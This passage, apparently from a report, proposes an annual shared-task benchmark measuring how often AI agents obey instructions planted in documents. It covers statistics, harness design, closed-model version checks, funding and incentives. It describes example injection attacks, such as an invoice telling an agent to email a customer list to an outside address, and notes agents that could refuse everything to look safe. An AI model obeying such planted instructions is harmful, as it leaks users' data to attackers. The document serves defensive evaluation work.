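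For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave four systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. About 30 mathematicians graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least one system passed on seven of the problems. The organisers published the problems, proofs, referees' reports, logs and costs within two weeks of the start of testing.

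Even this small event had technical failures. One system did not answer one problem because of a fault, and another team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run. A safety test with thousands of items would need a full rehearsal.

A third round followed in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for the five systems, whose scores ranged from zero to nine correct out of ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling results from the second and third rounds because the problems and the scoring had changed.

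First Proof shows that a small group can run sealed tests on leading models and publish nearly everything afterwards. But participants knew they would have to write proofs, and nobody was trying to make the systems misbehave.

### An annual test of planted instructions

Organisers could adapt the format to measure how often AI agents obey malicious instructions planted in documents. For example, a user asks an agent to list the invoices due this week. One invoice contains an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. A program checks whether the agent sent the email and whether its list of invoices is correct.

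The main score is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent follows the planted instruction. Organizers report it alongside the agent's success rate on harmless tasks, so that an agent can't look good by refusing everything.

The sets could look like this, with five different planted instructions for each scenario:

| Set | Scenarios | Attacked runs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public development set | 100 | 500 | Developers tune and debug their systems from January. |
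| Hidden test set | 300 | 1,500 | Organisers run a trial version in May on 60 of the scenarios, and the final version in September on all 300. |
| Single-use holdout set | 300 | 1,500 | Organisers run the final version once, straight after the test set. |

Half of the holdout scenarios use kinds of attack that appear in neither of the other sets. The other half use familiar kinds, and show whether a developer gained from the trial scores or from seeing test items. If the true attack success rate is 5%, chance could explain a gap of up to about 2.6 percentage points between the test set and the familiar half of the holdout. If a system does better on the test set by more than this, organisers could list it without ranking it.

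Each developer gets two submissions, the trial and the final version, and sees its trial score privately. LLMs4OL, a 2026 shared task on building ontologies (structured maps of concepts), similarly limited teams to five runs per task and gave them private feedback. Its *Test Set Release, Important Updates on Submissions, Evaluation, and Timeline* (2026) explains that public leaderboards had drawn attention towards small gains in score.

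#### Writing and checking the attacks

Organisers learn little about which agents are safer from an attack that works on no model, so they should try the attacks out beforehand. They shouldn't keep only the attacks that beat one of the competitors, though, because that would put that competitor at a disadvantage. Wohnig and colleagues argue that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, put five models at a disadvantage because its makers kept questions those models had failed. Organisers can avoid the problem by trying attacks on several open models that aren't in the ranking.

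Every scenario also needs a clean run, with no planted instruction, to show whether the agent can do the task and whether it makes the harmful mistake on its own. For example, an agent might carelessly send the customer list to the wrong address. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, doesn't count a deviation as a successful attack if it also occurred in a clean run.

The organisers could rank only agents that complete at least 80% as many tasks without planted instructions as a reference agent they run themselves. The results should also show how often each agent completes the user's harmless tasks when under attack, because an agent that ignores the planted instruction but abandons the invoices has still let the attacker disrupt the user's work.

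Fixed attacks understate what a persistent attacker can do. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on an agent model that runs on users' own devices, describes a test in which another language model revises each attack up to six times. Organisers could add a similar test and report its results separately, since each system would face different attacks.

#### The harness

The organisers' harness supplies a simulated mailbox, files and web pages, gives every agent the same tools and time, and records everything each agent does. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination contest, used a simple method that works when organisers can run the software themselves. Participants filled in a template that loaded their model and wrote out its answers, and the organisers ran it on test data participants never saw.

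Using the same settings for every model can make a test less realistic. In Gray Swan's contest on planted instructions, Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for ten of the 13 models to make the comparison fair to models without it, but customers may well leave it on. A test for buyers should use each product's normal settings and report the cost per task.

Cruz and Aji would score models and complete systems in separate tracks. In one track, each model would run inside the organisers' standard agent. In the other, developers would enter their whole product with its filters and other defences. Cruz and Aji suggest leaving the second track unranked in the first year while the organisers work out the rules for tools.

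#### Checking the AI judge

A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but not whether the agent's final message misled the user about it. An AI judge can assess that, if people check its work. Dziemian and colleagues used a judge that scored replies from 0 to 10. They set the pass mark at 7 based on experience in earlier contests, rather than tuning it on their own data. For *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of planted instructions, human annotators assessed a sample of the agents' runs.

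In the annual test, two people could each label up to 100 runs that the judge flagged and 300 that it passed for every system, without knowing which system produced them. Even if they found no failures among the 300, by the rule of three the judge could still have missed failures in up to 1% of the runs it passed. That is a lot when the rate being measured is 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.25% would require labeling 1,200 passed runs per system, so it is better to base the ranking on actions that a program can check and report the judge's findings separately.

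#### Reports and release

Each developer would have a month to submit a report covering the system's defences, the effect of removing each one, and the remedies that failed. If a developer didn't submit one, its scores would stay in the published table, marked as unexplained, so that nobody could hide a bad result by withholding the report.

Organisers would release the scenarios, harness and scoring code soon after announcing the results. They could hold back the most effective attacks for 90 days so that developers could fix the weaknesses those attacks exploit. Cruz and Aji similarly suggest delaying or partly redacting material that would help attackers.

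Next year's items will be new, so a lower attack success rate might only mean that the attacks are weaker. To measure this, organisers can keep several open agents unchanged and run them every year. If the attack success rate against them falls from 12% to 8%, the new attacks are easier to resist, because the agents can't have improved. The correction is imperfect, since new kinds of attack may affect old and new agents differently.

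### How many items are enough?

Suppose one system obeys 5% of planted instructions and another obeys 3%. The organisers want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two equally good systems. If each system has its own set of independent items, the number each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500.

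The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two scores. Because the divisor is the square of the difference, small differences take many items to detect. Telling 5% from 4% would take about 6,700 items per system.

Fewer items are needed if both systems are tested on the same ones. Some attacks will beat both systems and many will beat neither, and these don't help to separate them. If 2% of the attacks beat both systems, 3% beat only the weaker one and 1% beat only the stronger one, the failure rates are still 5% and 3%. But the variance of the difference falls from 0.0766 to 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and the number of items needed falls to about 780.

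Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of items needed. Five attacks on the same invoice task aren't independent, because an agent that is careless with invoices may obey several of them. If each scenario has *m* items and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of items needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For paired systems, ρ applies to the difference between their results. With five items per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 1,500 items provide about as much information as 830 independent ones, which is just enough for the paired comparison above.

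If the correlation were 0.5, the same 1,500 items would be equivalent to only 500 independent ones. Organisers should estimate the correlation from the development set before choosing the size of the test. Writing more scenarios usually helps more than adding attacks to each one. At a correlation of 0.2, for example, 750 scenarios with two attacks each would be equivalent to 1,250 independent items.

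Published item counts can therefore be misleading. The test in *Muse Glimmer 30B* has 949 attack scenarios built from 97 harmless tasks and 35 malicious ones. If results for scenarios that share a harmless task had a correlation of 0.2, the 949 scenarios would provide about as much information as 340 independent ones, and the repeated malicious tasks could reduce that further.

These figures apply to a single comparison. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, comparing every pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two apparent differences. Organisers should group the systems they can't tell apart instead of publishing a strict ranking.

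### What to do about closed models

Organisers can run an open model on their own machines, keep a copy and test it again years later. With a closed model, they send requests to the developer's servers and can't see what system produces the responses. The developer might update the model or add a filter during the test without telling anyone.

Cruz and Aji would require a version commitment, in which the developer names a version and promises not to change it during testing. The harness would also repeat some items. In their example, a model asked to convert 3/4 to a percentage answers 75% the first time and 0.75% the second. One such change proves little, because many models vary their answers at random.

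To catch a silent update, organisers should repeat items on which the model's behaviour is uncertain. They should use the trial to find attacks that the model obeys about half the time, then run 100 of them at the start and end of the final test. A change of more than about 14 percentage points would be unlikely by chance. Ordinary attacks are less useful for this because, if the model obeys 5% of them, 100 would produce about five failures, and a fall to one or two could easily be chance.

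Repeated items won't catch a developer that recognises the organisers' account and routes all of that account's requests to a specially protected version. Organisers could send some items through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. They could repeat this a month later to check whether customers are still getting the tested version. Cruz and Aji accept that version commitments can't rule out hidden changes, and would report closed models in a separate assurance tier.

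The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, tried a looser arrangement when it added a track for AI models in August 2026. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), companies ran their own models and declared the tools they used. All entries shared one leaderboard, with private models ranked for reference. Only publicly available models whose results the jury could reproduce were eligible for awards.

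A safety test could use three tiers:

| Tier | Who runs the system | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| High assurance | The organisers, on their own machines | Others can repeat the result on exactly the same system. |
| Medium assurance | The developer's servers answer the organisers' harness | The result covers the named version if the developer kept its promise. Repeated items give a partial check. |
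| Unverified | The developer, which sends in the outputs | The result is useful for research but shouldn't enter the ranking. |

First Proof's second round would mostly have fallen into the medium tier, because its organisers ran the participants' code but that code called commercial models over the internet. One table with the tiers clearly marked would be more useful than the separate leaderboards Cruz and Aji want for the two kinds of access, since a buyer choosing between an open and a closed model needs to compare them.

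### Who would organise it, and who would pay?

Wohnig and colleagues suggest that NIST, MLCommons or a new non-profit could host their exam. NIST has the most relevant experience, from TrojAI, and doesn't sell tests to developers. MLCommons already has relationships with the companies but depends on them for money. Whoever hosts the test, Cruz and Aji would have different groups set the rules, write the tasks, run the harness and report the results.

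Cost is a serious objection. At six hours per scenario and $75 an hour, writing 700 scenarios would cost about $315,000. Each system needs about 4,000 runs, including the trial and the clean runs, so testing 20 systems would cost about $80,000 at $1 a run or $800,000 at $10. Labels for the judge's verdicts might cost $100,000, and a permanent staff of four might cost $800,000. These rates are guesses, but with them the total would be between $1.3 million and $2 million a year. TREC cost its sponsors roughly $1.5 million a year.

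The cost of a run is the hardest part to predict. The ten problems in First Proof's second round cost $117 to run on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $4,799 on a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that was built on the same model but called it many more times. Organisers should therefore set a spending limit for each task.

Statistical prediction might reduce the number of runs. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) announced a contest to predict models' responses to hidden benchmark items from a small number of observed answers, and AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* (2026) later gave 20 November as the closing date. Good predictions could help organisers choose informative items, but they are a poor substitute for testing for finding unusual failures in a new model.

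A safety shared task could raise money as First Proof did, by seeking unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it might test. First Proof received some from Anthropic and OpenAI. Abouzaid and colleagues spent this money on creating problems and grading answers, and none on paying the board. They sought foundation grants to test systems from universities. People who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies for several months.

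IOAI let each organisation enter one model free, or two if it was a sponsor, and charged €25,000 for each additional model. Competitors could also nominate someone to the jury, subject to approval. These rules may be acceptable in an educational contest, but they would give competitors too much influence over a safety test. Public money should pay for the core staff, so that the organisers can publish a bad result without worrying about next year's budget. Developers could pay for the runs and appeal against scoring errors, but shouldn't vote on the results.

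### Why would developers take part?

A developer can benefit from a voluntary test, for example by using the attack data to fix its models or by advertising a good result. But a developer that expects a bad result has good reason not to take part, so the published scores would make the industry look safer than it is. Organisers can partly correct this by naming the developers that declined, as MLCommons does. Only one of the four systems in First Proof's second round came from a company.

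A government could give developers a stronger reason to take part by refusing to buy an agent that had no result from the latest round. Cioppa and colleagues favour secret tests for such purchases, but write that most businesses rely on public benchmarks or vendors' own scores. They call this the "most dangerous" option for the integrity of the test. In many places, a procurement rule could take effect without new legislation, but it wouldn't affect developers that don't want public contracts.

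The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety chapter generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers can choose different evaluators and tests, so their results may not be comparable. Regulators could accept results from a shared task as part of the evidence of compliance. A test of planted instructions would provide only a small part of that evidence, because the code also covers risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

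In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed making outside testing mandatory for leading developers. A legal requirement would stop developers from opting out of a test they expected to fail. If the law also placed evaluators inside each company, those evaluators could check which version of its model the company had entered. No outside test harness can do this reliably.

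Mistakes in a test do more harm when the test is compulsory. A faulty item in a voluntary contest spoils a ranking, but in a legal test it could delay a product or let a dangerous one through. Developers would need a right of appeal, which means letting someone independent examine the hidden items. It would be sensible to run several voluntary rounds before a law relied on the scores.

### Capture, narrow training and false assurance

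Large firms could control the test even without a vote on the results. They can afford to send experts to every meeting, and may push for scenarios that suit their own products. A complicated harness or a long required report would also burden a small developer more than a large one. Free entry for universities and small firms would help, as would a harness that runs on cheap machines. The committee that chooses the scenarios should include people who use agents and people who attack them, as well as developers.

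Developers will also train for the test. This is good if agents learn to resist planted instructions in general, but they may learn to resist only familiar kinds. *On Task, Off Track* tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such instructions. With up to three attempts per item, attacks with a fixed target succeeded on 3.2% of items, while attacks that aimed for a wrong answer close to what the user had asked for succeeded on 36.7%.

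Narrow training may explain part of that gap, but the other models also did worse on the second kind of attack, so that kind is probably harder to resist in general. The unfamiliar half of the holdout set would help separate these explanations. If every system does worse on that half, its attacks are probably harder. If one system does well on familiar attacks but falls far behind the other systems on new ones, its developer has probably trained it too narrowly.

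Buyers may treat a good score as a safety certificate. Wohnig and colleagues encourage this by describing their exam as a "high-confidence certificate". IOAI is more careful. Its rules state that a ranking "shall not constitute certification, endorsement or approval of any AI model", though a company may still advertise its rank.

Organisers can make a score's limits harder to overlook by publishing how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose an agent obeys none of the 1,500 planted instructions. After adjusting for clustering, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.36%. At that rate, an agent that read 10,000 documents with similar instructions would obey about 36 of them, and one may be enough to empty a bank account. The bound also doesn't apply to new kinds of attack, or to whether the same agent would help someone make a weapon. Organisers should print the kinds of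 attack covered, the tested version and the upper bound beside every score, and require developers to include them whenever they advertise the score.
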